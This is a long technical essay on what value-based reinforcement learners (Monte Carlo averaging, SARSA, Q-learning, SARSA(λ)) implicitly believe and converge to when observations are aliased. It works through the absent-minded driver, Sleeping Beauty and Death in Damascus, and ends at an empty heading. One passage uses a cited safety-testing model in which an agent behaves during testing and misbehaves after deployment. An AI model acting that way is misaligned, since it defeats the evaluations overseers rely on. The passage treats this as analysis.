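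Briggs exploits this error with another Dutch book. On Sunday, Beauty takes a bet that wins $15 on heads and loses $15 on tails. At each waking, she can take another bet that loses $20 on heads and wins $5 on tails. An evidential thirder values the waking bet at ⅓ · (−20) + ⅔ · 10 = 0, so a few extra cents would make her accept. She then loses about $5 however the coin lands. Briggs also proves that agents who accept exactly those bets for which the sum of P · N · X is positive are immune to Dutch books of this kind. Causal thirders and evidential double halfers bet this way.

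All these bets are additive, meaning that Beauty's choices cannot change how many times she wakes and the payoffs from different wakings add up. In the 2015 article on self-locating beliefs and rational choice, Conitzer proves that a causal thirder always achieves the best possible expected payoff in additive problems. The averaging learner therefore has no inferior rest point in these problems, provided it keeps trying both actions at every observation. The highway problem is not additive, because a driver who exits at the first junction never reaches the second.

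### Why double halfing with EDT agrees with the plan

The evidential double halfer's values equal the plan's in both columns of the table. Piccione and Rubinstein, and later Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022), presented the general result behind this, and Tewolde and colleagues proved it again. To derive it, suppose the agent considers switching to action a at every moment with observation o while keeping the rest of its policy. Take a history h that contains k such moments, has probability P(h) under the changed policy, and yields u(h).

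Double halfing divides P(h) by P(o), the probability that o occurs at all, and gives each of the k moments an equal share. At each of these moments, the evidential reasoner expects the payoff of the whole history. Adding up the k moments cancels the division by k:

value of a = Σ k · (1/k) · [P(h) ÷ P(o)] · u(h) = Σ P(h) · u(h) ÷ P(o),

where the sum runs over the histories that contain o. The agent's choice at o cannot affect whether o occurs in the first place, so P(o) is the same for every a. Nor can the choice affect the histories that never contain o. The action that looks best to the evidential double halfer is therefore the one that gives the whole plan its highest payoff. Beauty is certain to wake, so P(o) = 1 and even the numbers agree.

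In this derivation, a can be a random mixture of actions, which matters on the highway. If the learner sticks to a single action for each trip, its average is 0 for exiting and 1 for continuing, however it counts, so it learns to always continue and gets 1 per trip. To do better, it has to keep the same *probability* of continuing for the whole trip, draw from it separately at each junction, and record a separate average for each probability it tries. With one record per trip, the average for p approaches the plan's value 4p − 3p², which is highest at p = 2/3. With one record per visit, the learner chooses as an evidential thirder would and settles near p = 0.53, the policy with the highest average return per visit. Double counting then lowers its average return by about 0.06 per trip.

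*Predictable Exploration*, a forum post about agents that face predictors, similarly suggests exploring over whole policies rather than single actions. An agent that occasionally takes a random action learns only what happens when it takes that action unpredictably. If its exploration were predictable but it still tried one action at a time, it could not discover which mixture of actions is best.

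Agreement with the plan also holds only when choices are changed at one observation at a time. Tewolde and colleagues give an example with two observations. At the first, which can occur twice in a row, the agent chooses L, C or R. At the second, it chooses X or Y. The sequence L, R, X gives a reward of 5, the sequence R, Y gives 1, and all others give 0. An agent whose policy is R and Y gets 1 and can't do better by changing its choice at only one observation, so an evidential double halfer would ratify this policy. But if the agent switched to X and also chose L or R with equal probability, its expected reward would be ½ · ½ · 5 = 1.25.

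A causal thirder can do even worse in this problem. If the policy is C and X, it earns 0, and the causal thirder has no reason to change it, because the payoff of 5 needs both L and R and so no single departure earns anything. The evidential double halfer does have a reason, since she can consider mixing L and R at every visit. But a learner that stored values only for single actions would record 0 for L, C and R, and learn nothing from them.

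To escape the policy R and Y, a learner would have to fix its choices at both observations for the whole episode and compare complete policies. Even the number of deterministic policies grows exponentially with the number of observations, and with two actions at each of 20 observations there are more than a million.

### Averages that contain two credences

Picking one random visit per episode gives exact double halfing for Beauty because her choices do not affect how many times she wakes, but the driver's choices do affect how many junctions he reaches. Suppose, as before, that he makes 900 trips and continues with probability 2/3, independently at each junction. On 300 trips he exits at once, which gives 300 records of 0 for "exit". On 200 trips he continues and then exits for a payoff of 4. The learner picks the first junction on half of these trips and the second on the other half, so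 "continue" and "exit" get 100 records of 4 each. On the remaining 400 trips he passes both exits, and each trip gives a record of 1 for "continue".

The average for "exit" is 400/400 = 1, and for "continue" it is 800/500 = 1.6. The first junction supplies 3/4 of the records for "exit" but only 3/5 of those for "continue", while the double halfer's credence in being at the first junction is 2/3 for both actions. The shares differ because exiting at the first junction leaves the learner only that visit to pick, whereas continuing creates a second visit that the learner may pick instead.

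For a general p, the entries are 4p/(2 + p) for exiting and (4 − 2p)/(1 + p) for continuing. They are equal at p ≈ 0.869, where the plan is worth 1.21. A true causal double halfer would value exiting at 2p and continuing at (1 − p/2)(4 − 3p) + p/2, and would settle at p ≈ 0.743, where the plan is worth 1.316. A learner with a simulator could reproduce those values by finishing a trip, picking one of the junctions at random, and returning the simulator to that junction. It would draw the action it wants to test only then, so the action couldn't influence which junction it picked.

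Textbooks also describe a more common alternative to counting every visit. In *first-visit averaging*, the learner records only the first use of each action at an observation in each episode. On the highway this makes no difference to "exit", which the driver can do only once per trip, so that entry is still 4p/(1 + p). He can continue twice, but only the first time counts, and that is always at the first junction. The entry for "continue" is therefore 4 − 3p. The two are equal when

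4p = (4 − 3p)(1 + p), or 3p² + 3p − 4 = 0,

which gives p ≈ 0.758 and an expected payoff of about 1.308. The learner loses only 0.025 per trip compared with the best plan, but no single credence explains its choice. At its rest point, the entry for "exit" gives the first junction a weight of 0.57, and the entry for "continue" gives it a weight of 1.

In Sleeping Beauty, the weight that first-visit averaging gives to heads depends on how often the learner takes the action. The learner can accept for the first time on Tuesday only if it declined on Monday. If it accepts with probability q, records from heads, tails-and-Monday and tails-and-Tuesday therefore occur in the ratio 1 : 1 : (1 − q), and heads has a weight of 1/(3 − q) in the entry for "accept". This weight is close to the thirder's 1/3 when the learner rarely accepts, and reaches the halfer's 1/2 when it always does.

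A designer can also redefine the entries on purpose. Perkins's *Reinforcement Learning for POMDPs Based on Action Values and Stochastic Optimization* introduces a new definition of action value to give a learner that compares these values a sound theoretical basis even when its observations don't reveal the state.

### Repeating what has worked before

The averaging learner repeats what brought high rewards in the past, and it ends up acting as causal decision theory recommends. Oesterheld (2018), in *Doing what has worked well in the past leads to evidential decision theory*, argues for what looks like the opposite conclusion. The paper considers an agent facing a series of Newcomb-like problems, in which its choice is evidence about something it does not cause, such as what a predictor has already done. The agent follows what psychologists call the law of effect, doing in each new problem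 whatever brought high rewards in similar problems before. The average reward from past cases in which it took a certain action estimates the expected reward *given* that action, which is exactly what evidential decision theory tells agents to maximise. Oesterheld calls the result trivial to prove, but thinks it useful for understanding how simple learning procedures behave in such problems.

The two results are compatible, because an average over past cases reflects whatever correlations those cases contained. Oesterheld's argument holds only if past actions were correlated with the agent's other actions, or with the predictor's guess, in the same way as the present choice is. For a forgetful agent, this means having taken the same action at every indistinguishable moment of a past episode. If it drew each action independently, an evidential estimate from its records is also a causal one.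 The agent must also count each past problem once, with its total payoff, to avoid the evidential thirder's double counting.

Conitzer's Three Awakenings example shows how much the link matters. Beauty wakes exactly three times, with no coin toss, and presses Left or Right each time. She gets $200 if she never presses Right, $300 if she presses it once, nothing if twice, and $100 if three times. Every run has three wakings, so thirders and halfers agree on all credences, and it makes no difference whether a learner counts visits or episodes.

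Suppose a learner has learned to press Right and explores by pressing Left with probability 0.01, independently at each waking. When it tries Left, it almost always presses Right at the other two wakings and gets nothing. Its averages are about $6 for Left and $98 for Right, so it keeps pressing Right and earns about $100 per run. It presses Left at all three wakings in only one run in a million. If it kept each exploratory choice for the whole run, its averages would be $200 for Left and $100 for Right, and it would switch to Left. It would earn even more, an average of about $221 per run, if it kept a probability for the whole run instead, pressing Right about 15% of the time with a fresh draw at each waking.

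## What do SARSA and Q-learning learn when they bootstrap?

The learners described so far wait for the episode to end before they record a return. SARSA and Q-learning bootstrap, which means they update their entries after every step and use an existing entry to estimate the rest of the return. This matters for the implicit credence because, when observations are aliased, the existing entry is itself an average over states that look alike.

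### The two update rules

Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling, in *Learning Policies with External Memory*, give the SARSA update, which in the present notation is

Q(o, a) ← Q(o, a) + α[r + γQ(o′, a′) − Q(o, a)].

Here, o is the current observation, a the action the agent takes, r the reward that follows, o′ the next observation and a′ the action the agent actually takes there. Q(o, a) is the table's entry for taking a at o. For the driver, the discount factor γ is 1. The sum r + γQ(o′, a′) is the *target*, and the step size α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far the entry moves towards it. If the episode ends after the action, the target is just r.

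Q-learning differs in one term. It looks up the best entry at the next observation, whatever the agent does there:

Q(o, a) ← Q(o, a) + α[r + γ max Q(o′, b) − Q(o, a)],

where the maximum runs over all actions b available at o′. SARSA therefore estimates the value of the policy that the agent is following, and Q-learning estimates the value of always choosing the highest entry from the next step on. When the agent can see the true state, both shortcuts are sound, because the next state's entry sums up everything that matters about the future from there.

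### Averaging twice

A learner that averages complete returns combines those from both junctions because it cannot tell them apart, but each return is what actually happened after that visit. A bootstrapping learner also mixes the junctions in the targets it learns from. A driver who continues at the first junction always arrives at the second, but the value estimate he uses there is the one for junctions in general, and much of the experience behind it comes from first junctions.

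Allen, Kirtland and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy*, work out which problem such a learner solves, and call it the *effective MDP*. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a problem in which the agent observes everything about the present that bears on the future. The states of the effective MDP are the agent's observations, and its rewards and transitions are averages over the hidden states behind each observation, weighted by how often the policy visits them. Without discounting, those weights are the thirding credences. One-step bootstrapping computes the values of this averaged problem, whereas complete returns give the values of the real hidden states, averaged once at the end.

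The effective MDP behaves as if the agent's location were redrawn after every step. A driver who continues with probability 2/3 has credence 3/5 in being at the first junction. If he continues and meets another junction, the effective MDP again places him at the first with probability 3/5, although on the real highway he cannot be there.

*Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994) describes two observations that both lead, with no immediate reward, to the same third observation. The agent reliably receives a reward of 2 one step later if it started from the first, but not if it started from the second. One-step learning still gives both the same value, because it uses only the immediate reward and the estimated value of the next observation, which are the same in both cases.

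### The driver under SARSA

Exiting ends the trip, so there is nothing to look up, and the entry for "exit" is the same as with complete returns: 4p/(1 + p). Continuing at the second junction also ends the trip, with a payoff of 1. Only continuing at the first junction makes the learner bootstrap. The next action there is to continue with probability p and to exit with probability 1 − p, so at the rest of the learning process

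continue = [p · continue + (1 − p) · exit + p · 1] ÷ (1 + p).

Multiplying by 1 + p and cancelling leaves

continue = (1 − p) · exit + p.

The difference comes from the targets, as the 900 trips at p = 2/3 show. The driver continues 1,000 times on these trips. On 400 of those occasions he is at the second junction, and the target is 1. On the other 600 he is at the first junction, and the target is the entry for his next action, which is "continue" 400 times and "exit" 200 times. The entry for "exit" is 1.6. The entry for "continue" settles at 1.2, while the complete returns after the same 1,000 choices average 1.6.

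| Probability of continuing, p | "Exit", either method | "Continue", complete returns | "Continue", SARSA | Expected payoff of the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1 | 2.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/2 | 1.33 | 2 | 1.17 | 1.25 |
| 2/3 | 1.60 | 1.60 | 1.20 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At the best plan, then, SARSA finds exiting better by 0.4 and moves away from it. Its two entries are equal when the entry for "exit" is 1, which happens at p = 1/3. There the plan is worth 4/3 − 1/3 = 1, instead of the 4/3 available at p = 2/3. The driver could have earned the same by always continuing. (The entries also tie at p = 0, where both are zero, but the slightest exploration makes continuing look better.)

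As the payoff b at the second exit rises above 2, SARSA's policy falls further short of the best plan. SARSA rests at p = 1/(b − 1), where its policy is still worth exactly 1. In the safety-testing problem of Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, misbehaving after deployment has a payoff of b = 10. Under the best plan, the agent behaves with probability 5/9 and its expected payoff is 2.78. At SARSA's rest point, it behaves with probability 1/9, so it fails the test with probability 8/9, and its expected payoff is 1.

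None of the four pairings of credence and decision rule produces this. The entry for "exit" still contains the thirder's credence of being at the first junction, which is 3/4 at p = 1/3. But at that policy a causal reasoner would be indifferent between the two actions only with a credence of 1/2, and the double halfer's credence is 5/6. SARSA misestimates the consequences of continuing. Suppose the payoff of the first exit rises from 0 to 1 while the policy stays at p = 2/3. SARSA's entry for "continue" rises by 0.2, although someone who continues can no longer take the first exit. With complete returns, the entry does not change. SARSA is therefore exactly equivalent to thirding with causal decision theory only when it learns from complete returns.

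Oddly, SARSA is right about how much the policy as a whole is worth. If one weights its two entries by the probabilities of the actions, the result is

p · continue + (1 − p) · exit = 4p − 3p²,

which is the plan's expected payoff. Redrawing the location after each step changes neither the expected number of junctions per trip nor the average earnings per junction, so the total comes out correctly. Complete returns do the opposite: they overstate what a trip earns but compare the two actions correctly. A learner can thus report its own performance accurately and still be wrong about how to improve it.

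The error disappears when the action doesn't affect what comes next. In Sleeping Beauty's $1.10 bet, suppose SARSA estimates the value of a waking as V. Only one waking in three, the Monday waking after tails, leads to another, so bootstrapping adds V/3 to the entries for both accepting and declining. The entry for accepting therefore stays $0.30 below the entry for declining, the same difference that a causal thirder calculates.

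### Between one step and the whole return

SARSA(λ) is a family of algorithms whose parameter λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much they bootstrap. The learner keeps an *eligibility trace* for each observation-action pair, a number that rises when the agent uses the pair and then shrinks by the factor γλ at every step. After each step, the learner corrects every pair's value estimate in proportion to its trace, so an unexpected outcome also changes the estimates for earlier actions. This is ordinary SARSA at λ = 0 and, as Peshkin and colleagues explain, a pure Monte Carlo method at λ = 1, where it learns only from complete returns.

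On the highway, the target for continuing at the first junction becomes a mixture. The next entry has weight 1 − λ, and the payoff that in fact follows has weight λ. Setting the entries for "exit" and "continue" equal gives

3(1 + λ)p² + (3λ − 1)p − 4λ = 0.

This holds for the conventional *accumulating* trace, which adds 1 at each use. A *replacing* trace instead resets to 1 at each use. *Reinforcement Learning with Replacing Eligibility Traces* (Singh and Sutton, 1996) points out that only the accumulating trace gives greater credit to repeated events. The choice of trace matters here because a driver who continues twice repeats an event. *Action Value Based Reinforcement Learning for POMDPs* (Perkins, 2001) tabulates the updates under both kinds of trace for another problem with two indistinguishable steps. The same calculation for the driver with replacing traces gives 3p² + (4λ − 1)p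 − 4λ = 0.

| λ | Rest point, accumulating | Expected payoff | Rest point, replacing | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.47 | 1.22 | 0.48 | 1.23 |
| 0.25 | 0.55 | 1.29 | 0.58 | 1.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 1.32 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 1.33 | 0.74 | 1.32 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.76 | 1.31 |

With accumulating traces, the rest point steadily approaches the best plan as λ increases, and λ = 0.25 already recovers almost nine tenths of what one-step SARSA loses. With replacing traces, the rest point passes the best plan at λ = 0.5 and ends at 0.76, the same rest point as first-visit averaging. Bootstrapping undervalues continuing, but ignoring repeat visits overvalues it, and on this road the two errors cancel at λ = 0.5.

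Eligibility traces worked well in early experiments on aliased problems. Loch and Singh (1998), in *Using Eligibility Traces to Find the Best Memoryless Policy*, argued that the discouraging results of the time concerned only worst cases for algorithms without traces. They ran SARSA(λ) with replacing traces and λ = 0.9 on four problems from the literature. In a grid world where the agent sees only its eight neighbouring squares, SARSA(λ) found a policy that needs a total of 416 steps from the 46 starting squares. An exhaustive search had found the same policy to be the best memoryless one. An agent that saw its position would need 404 steps. For two smaller problems, Loch and Singh evaluated every deterministic memoryless policy, 4,096 in one case and 243 in the other, and confirmed that SARSA(λ) had found the best.

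The fourth problem was an office with 89 states and noisy sensors, where checking every policy was impractical. The learned policy reached the goal in 77% of trials, compared with 58.6% for the best earlier method that estimated the state, though that method typically needed fewer steps.

Loch and Singh explain the success much as the driver's case would suggest. Hidden states that share an observation push its entry toward different values, and looking further ahead lets the learner reach evidence that is no longer ambiguous. Values of λ between 0.8 and 0.975 worked best, which surprised them a little because Singh and colleagues had recommended λ = 1 for problems with hidden state. But the point where estimates come to rest doesn't determine how noisy they are on the way there, and complete returns usually vary more between episodes than one-step targets do. The experiments also don't resolve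 the driver's difficulty. Loch and Singh scored only the policy that always takes the highest entry, so "best" meant best among deterministic policies, and on the highway the best of those earns 1.

Allen and colleagues use a gap between the value estimates at λ = 0 and λ = 1 as a sign of aliasing, since every λ leads to the same values if the observations reveal the state. For the driver's "continue" entry, the gap is 0.4 at p = 2/3. It vanishes at p = 1, because every trip then ends at the motel and all the returns are equal. They prove that if any policy produces a gap, almost all policies do, so policies like p = 1 are rare exceptions.

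Some aliased problems never produce a gap between the estimates. In a parity-check example, the agent sees two colours in turn and must then go up if they belong to the same family and down if they don't. Without memory, every observation has an expected return of zero under every policy, so all the estimates agree even though the agent needs memory to choose correctly. Adding a small random memory nearly always produced a gap.

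They also trained recurrent networks to shrink the gap, which pushes the networks to store information that distinguishes one situation from another. On four hard tasks, including a version of Pac-Man with only short-range sensors, these agents did better than the same networks trained without the extra objective. The networks were trained with a policy-gradient method, whose critic bootstraps and so can have the same bias.

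### Whose credence does Q-learning have?

Q-learning can learn from data that another policy gathered. When the agent observes the true state, any policy that keeps trying every action leads to the same values in the end. Singh and colleagues argue that no algorithm can keep this advantage when the state is hidden. The policy that gathered the data affects how often each hidden state lies behind an observation, and therefore affects the learned values.

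Suppose that the data come from a driver who continues with probability 1/2. First junctions then make up 2/3 of his visits and second junctions 1/3. Q-learning values exiting at ⅓ · 4 = 1.33. At the first junction, the target for continuing is the higher of the two entries, so

continue = ⅔ · 1.33 + ⅓ · 1 = 1.22.

Exiting looks better than continuing, so the learned policy always exits, which earns 0. A learner that averaged the complete returns in the same data would have chosen to continue.

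Q-learning still learns to exit, the worst possible policy, when the recorded trips follow the best plan, p = 2/3. The table entries are then 1.6 for exiting and 1.36 for continuing. If the data come from a driver who continues less than a third of the time, the entry for "exit" falls below 1 and the entry for "continue" is exactly 1, so Q-learning learns to continue and earns 1. The data have this effect because Q-learning uses the credence of the driver who made the recorded trips, but assumes that a different driver, who always takes the action with the higher entry, takes over from the next step. A driver who follows the learned policy of always exiting never reaches a second junction, but the table still gives second junctions a third or more of the weight.

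Many systems store past steps in a *replay buffer* and update on random samples from it. The buffer mixes trips from every policy the learner has recently followed, which can break the cancellation that gave both actions the same credence. Suppose it holds 900 trips at p = 2/3 and 900 at p = 1/3. The first junction accounts for 900 of the 1,300 exits and 900 of the 1,400 continuations, so the credence in the first junction is 0.69 in the entry for exiting and 0.64 in the entry for continuing. The trips at p = 1/3 supply most of the exits at the first junction, while those at p = 2/3 supply most of the continuations at the second. The mismatch is slight here, but it grows with the difference between the old and new policies. In the extreme case where half the trips follow a policy of always exiting and half follow a policy of always continuing, every recorded exit comes from the first junction.

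SARSA is less exposed to this when it learns only from its current behaviour. Peshkin and colleagues regard its dependence on the policy as an asset when states are hidden, because the value of an observation under a policy can only be measured while the agent follows that policy. In fully observable problems, this dependence is often seen as a drawback.

### What the convergence theorems promise

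Singh and colleagues proved in 1994 that Q-learning converges on aliased observations if the policy that gathers the data stays fixed and gives every action a nonzero probability. The proof also assumes that the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate and that the hidden state is ergodic, meaning its long-run visit proportions are stable and don't depend on where the agent starts. The entries converge to the solution of the averaged problem's equations, which weight each hidden state by its frequency given the observation and the action.

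They saw this as a problem for standard methods, because the solution is generally not the desired value and the resulting policy is deterministic. In their example with two indistinguishable states, the best deterministic policy gains R at most once and then loses R at every step after that, while choosing between the two actions at random breaks even on average.

More recent theorems extend the result to agents with some memory. In *Convergence of Finite Memory Q-Learning for POMDPs*, Kara and Yüksel (2021) study an agent that conditions on a window of its last few observations and actions. Convergence again requires a fixed exploration policy under which the hidden state is ergodic. They also show that the limit is the optimal solution of an approximate problem in which the window replaces the agent's full beliefs about the state.

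Whether that solution is good in the original problem depends on *filter stability*, which means that if an observer starts with the wrong beliefs about the hidden state and updates them on what it sees, the effect of the initial mistake gradually fades. If it fades exponentially fast, the loss compared with the best policy that uses the whole history also shrinks exponentially as the window grows. Without filter stability, a longer window is not guaranteed to reduce the loss, because an event from before the window may matter indefinitely.

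Recurrent networks summarise the past differently. The general term for any such summary is an *agent state*, which the agent updates from its previous value, the last action and the new observation. *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* (Sinha and Mahajan, 2024) gives conditions under which a policy that uses only the agent state can do as well as one that uses the whole history. Once the agent state and the action are known, the rest of the history must not improve the prediction of the next reward or the next agent state. The driver's observation of a junction, on its own, fails both conditions, because the history determines whether exiting gives a reward of 0 or 4 and whether continuing leads to another junction.

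Sinha, Geist and Mahajan (2025) prove convergence even when those conditions fail, in *Convergence of regularized agent-state-based Q-learning in POMDPs*. They too assume a fixed exploration policy under which the process settles into a limiting distribution and every pair of agent state and action keeps occurring, and they require a discount factor below 1. They replace the maximum in the Q-learning target with a smoothed one that rewards randomness, as many practical systems do. The learned policy therefore mixes its actions, which plain Q-learning cannot do at its limit. But the proportions depend on the gap between the entries and the strength of the smoothing, and they need not match those of the best plan.

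In a test problem with four hidden states and two observations, 25 runs of 100,000 steps ended at the values the theorem predicts, and those values depend on the exploration policy. Sinha and colleagues say they cannot guarantee the best policy available to the agent. They also analyse a variant that keeps a separate table for each phase of a repeating cycle. With a two-phase cycle that restarted on every trip, the driver's junctions would fall in different tables and he would get home every time, but only because the clock serves as memory.

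All of these theorems assume that the policy used to gather data is fixed. If a learner chooses actions using its own learned values, each change in its policy also changes the credence implicit in those values, and it may keep switching between policies forever.

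## Do value-based learners settle down, and on what?

Suppose the driver acts on his own estimates as he learns. He averages complete returns and is *ε-greedy*: at each junction he takes the action with the higher entry with probability 1 − ε, and the other action with probability ε. If ε is 0.1, he continues with probability 0.9 or 0.1, depending on which action he currently favours. The averages then approach these values:

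| Favoured action | Probability of continuing | Entry for "exit" | Entry for "continue" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 0.9 | 1.89 | 1.16 |
| Exit | 0.1 | 0.36 | 3.45 |

Favouring either action makes the other look better, because it changes how often he reaches the second junction, so he keeps switching. One-step SARSA and Q-learning have different entries for "continue", but they switch for the same reason.

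He favours continuing more often than exiting. While he favours continuing, he seldom exits, so the entry for "exit" rises slowly. When it overtakes the entry for "continue", he starts exiting on almost every trip, usually for a payoff of 0, and the "exit" entry soon drops again. With a small constant step size, both entries eventually hover around 1.18, he favours continuing on about 86% of trips, and his average payoff is about 1.06. With ε = 0.01, he favours continuing on 98% of trips and his average payoff is almost exactly 1.

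The best plan, which continues with probability 2/3, earns 1.33 on average. Switching between two nearly deterministic policies earns much less, because the driver usually favours the same action at both junctions of a trip, much as if he had tossed a coin once in the bar to decide for the whole trip.

### What a learner can converge to

Bell and colleagues study this kind of feedback in problems where rewards and transitions depend on the agent's policy as well as its action. They give the example of a self-driving car that chooses at random each day between careful and aggressive driving. Other drivers don't know which it has chosen, so careful driving causes fewer accidents and takes only slightly longer. But if such cars become known for always driving carefully, people start to cut in front of them, and careful driving loses some of its value.

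They call a policy *strongly ratifiable* if it uses only actions that are best given that the agent is following it, which is the standard the causal thirder applied on the highway. A policy is *weakly ratifiable* if the actions it uses are equally good, even if an unused action would be better.

Bell and colleagues prove that if a learner's policy converges, its limit is strongly ratifiable in every state the learner visits infinitely often. They assume that the learner's probability of taking the highest-valued action approaches 1, and that if the policy converges, the learner's value estimates converge to the true action values under the limiting policy. If the limiting policy used an inferior action, the estimates would eventually reflect the difference and the learner would stop using that action, so the policy couldn't be the limit. The same argument rules out a limit that neglects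 a better action, provided the learner keeps trying every action.

If the learner stops trying some actions, its value estimates for them may stay wrong, and the theorem guarantees only weak ratifiability. This is a weak condition that every deterministic policy meets, because it uses only one action in each state.

A strongly ratifiable policy always exists if rewards and transitions vary continuously with the policy. The proof maps each policy to the set of policies that use only actions that are best under the original policy. Continuity gives this map a closed graph, so by Kakutani's fixed-point theorem some policy belongs to its own set. On the highway, the action that looks better changes between p = 0 and p = 1, so the two entries must be equal somewhere in between.

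### Where aliasing fits this picture

The highway resembles a problem of this type with a single state, "junction". Exiting has an average return of 4p/(1 + p), which depends on how often the driver continues, just as the value of careful driving depends on how often the car drives carefully. In Bell and colleagues' setting, the policy can affect the outcome directly, for instance because somebody has predicted the policy, whereas on the highway the payoffs at each junction are fixed and the policy matters only because it determines how often the shared observation comes from each junction.

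The hidden state also persists from one step to the next. In Bell and colleagues' model, the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the current state, the action and the policy, not on earlier events. At a junction, earlier events do matter, because a driver who has just continued must be at the second junction, although his observation is the same as before.

Persistence does not undermine the convergence argument for a learner that averages complete returns. Its entries approach the visit-weighted averages of the true returns, so any policy it settles on is one that a causal thirder would ratify. SARSA's limiting policy must also use only the actions with the highest entries, but bootstrapping makes its estimates of the value of continuing inaccurate. Bell and colleagues leave partial observability and imperfect memory for further work.

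They show that when outcomes depend directly on the policy, the optimal policy may not be even weakly ratifiable. Aliasing is more benign in this respect, since with complete returns the best plan for an aliased problem is always ratifiable, as Piccione and Rubinstein proved. It is still unclear whether the learner reaches that plan.

### When the learner cannot get there

In Death in Damascus, an agent chooses between staying in Damascus and fleeing to Aleppo. Death has predicted the agent's policy and waits in each city with the probability that the agent goes there. The agent gets 10 if it avoids Death and 0 otherwise. Whichever city the agent favours is more dangerous, so the only ratifiable policy is to choose each with probability 1/2. An ε-greedy learner with little exploration never chooses the two cities with equal probability, so it cannot converge.

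A less crude choice rule does not guarantee convergence either. A *softmax* learner chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(entry ÷ temperature), so it can mix in any proportion, and it becomes greedier as the temperature falls. Bell and colleagues construct a three-action "Repellor Problem" and prove that a slowly cooling softmax learner almost surely never converges on it. The only ratifiable policy is again the even mixture. Near that mixture, an action yields more reward the more often the agent uses it, so any slight preference reinforces itself. Far from it, each action's reward is the probability of the next action in a cycle, which keeps the learner's policy changing.

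In their simulations, softmax learners often did find the right policy. They changed Death in Damascus so that meeting Death in Aleppo gives a reward of 5, which makes going to Aleppo with probability 2/3 both optimal and the only ratifiable policy. They set the temperature after n steps to n^(−α) and ran at least 20,000 simulations of 5,000 steps for each value of α. Learners whose temperature fell slowly enough reliably found the right mixture. The success rate had a noticeable kink at α = 0.5.

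In one version of rock-paper-scissors, the opponent played with the learner's own probabilities, and the learner received −10 for a loss and only 1 for a win. Five softmax runs failed to settle. Five ε-greedy runs cycled between the three actions, and each cycle took longer than the last because the learner's value estimates average over the whole past, so changing their order takes more and more new evidence. Bell and colleagues conjecture, without proof, that neither learner can converge in this game.

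A learner that never settles may still use each action with a stable long-run frequency. For one-state problems in which exploration dies out, Bell and colleagues prove that all actions with positive long-run frequency must be equally good when used all the time. The driver earns 0 by always exiting and 1 by always continuing, so if his exploration died out, he could not favour both actions a positive share of the time in the long run. This agrees with the calculation above, in which he favours exiting on 14% of trips when ε is 0.1 and on 2% when ε is 0.01.

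### Counterexamples and smoother choice rules

Longer returns don't stop the switching. Perkins proves this with a problem close to the driver's, in which the agent chooses between actions 0 and 1 twice in a row, has the same observation both times, and earns more if its two choices differ. If it nearly always chooses 0, its entry for 0 comes mostly from episodes in which it chose 0 twice, and its entry for 1 comes mostly from episodes in which it chose each action once. The entry for 1 is therefore higher, and the reverse holds if it nearly always chooses 1. The proof covers ε-greedy SARSA(λ) for every λ from 0 to 1 and all sufficiently small ε. It refutes a conjecture that the algorithm would converge on any such problem if λ were close enough to 1.

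Bootstrapping can cause switching even where complete returns would not. *Learning in a State of Confusion* (Crook, 2006) analyses a four-state example from *On the Existence of Fixed Points for Q-Learning and Sarsa* (Perkins and Pendrith, 2002). The agent's only choice is at observation A. A short route gives an immediate reward of 0.1 and leads to a state where the next reward is −1. A longer route, through B, leads to a state where the next reward is +1. The agent observes C in both final states and returns to A from either.

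Q-learning has one entry for C, so it gives C the same value whichever route the agent took. With a discount factor of 0.9 and ε = 0.01, an agent that favours the long route learns that C is worth 5.63. The short route then looks better, at 5.17 against 4.56, because it reaches C a step sooner. An agent that favours the short route learns that C is worth −3.62. The long route then looks better, at −2.93 against −3.15, because it delays the loss. The learner therefore alternates between the routes, although the long one is clearly better.

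Perkins and Pendrith attribute the problem to the discontinuity of ε-greedy choice, where a tiny change in two nearly equal entries can reverse the agent's behaviour. They prove that Q-learning and SARSA have at least one fixed point on aliased observations if the action probabilities vary continuously with the entries, as they do under softmax. On the highway, a softmax learner that averages complete returns has a fixed point at p ≈ 0.58 when the temperature is 1, and at p ≈ 0.65 when it is 0.1. As the temperature approaches zero, the fixed point approaches the best plan, p = 2/3. Unlike the ε-greedy driver, the softmax driver mixes within each trip, because he draws a new action at each junction from the same moderate probabilities.

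But the theorem doesn't guarantee that learning will reach a fixed point, or that the policy there will be any good. In the four-state example, according to Crook, the softmax learner settled on the worse of the two routes. The ε-greedy learner kept switching but spent most of its time on the better one.

*A Convergent Form of Approximate Policy Iteration* (Perkins and Precup) gives a stronger guarantee under a stronger condition, for a learner that evaluates each policy fully with SARSA before moving to the next. If the policy responds weakly enough to changes in the entries, each round brings any two starting policies closer together, so the learner converges to the same policy wherever it starts. How weak the response must be depends on the environment, which the learner usually doesn't know. A weak response also limits how strongly the learner can favour an action it has correctly found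 to be much better.

A learner can also stop exploring. Crook shows that if the four-state learner switches to purely greedy choice at a discount factor of 0.9, it may change routes several more times, but each change lowers an entry. Eventually the long route's entry reaches its floor of 2.99 and the short route's entry falls just below it. The learner then never tries the short route again. Similarly, a driver who stopped exploring while his entries hovered near 1.18 would end up always continuing. That policy is only weakly ratifiable, because if he still exited occasionally, he would learn that exiting is worth 2 on average.

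The same instability affects learners that can observe the true state but estimate values with a function approximator, because the approximator may link its estimates for different states. Gopalan and Thoppe (2022) ran a variant of the deep Q-learning algorithm DQN three times on a problem with two states and two actions in *Demystifying Approximate Value-based RL with ε-greedy Exploration*. The approximator could represent the optimal values exactly, and every run started from the same near-optimal policy. One run converged to the optimal policy, one converged to an inferior policy, and one ended up alternating between two inferior policies.

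To explain such behaviour, Gopalan and Thoppe divide the parameter space into regions within which the greedy policy stays the same. At a boundary between two regions, the policy on each side may push the parameters across to the other. The learner then slides along the boundary, following a weighted average of the two updates, as the driver does when his two entries stay nearly equal. The parameters can eventually converge while the policy keeps switching. *Feature-Based Aggregation and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) calls this *chattering*. An engineer who watched only the parameters could conclude that training had finished.

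### Settling on the worse plan

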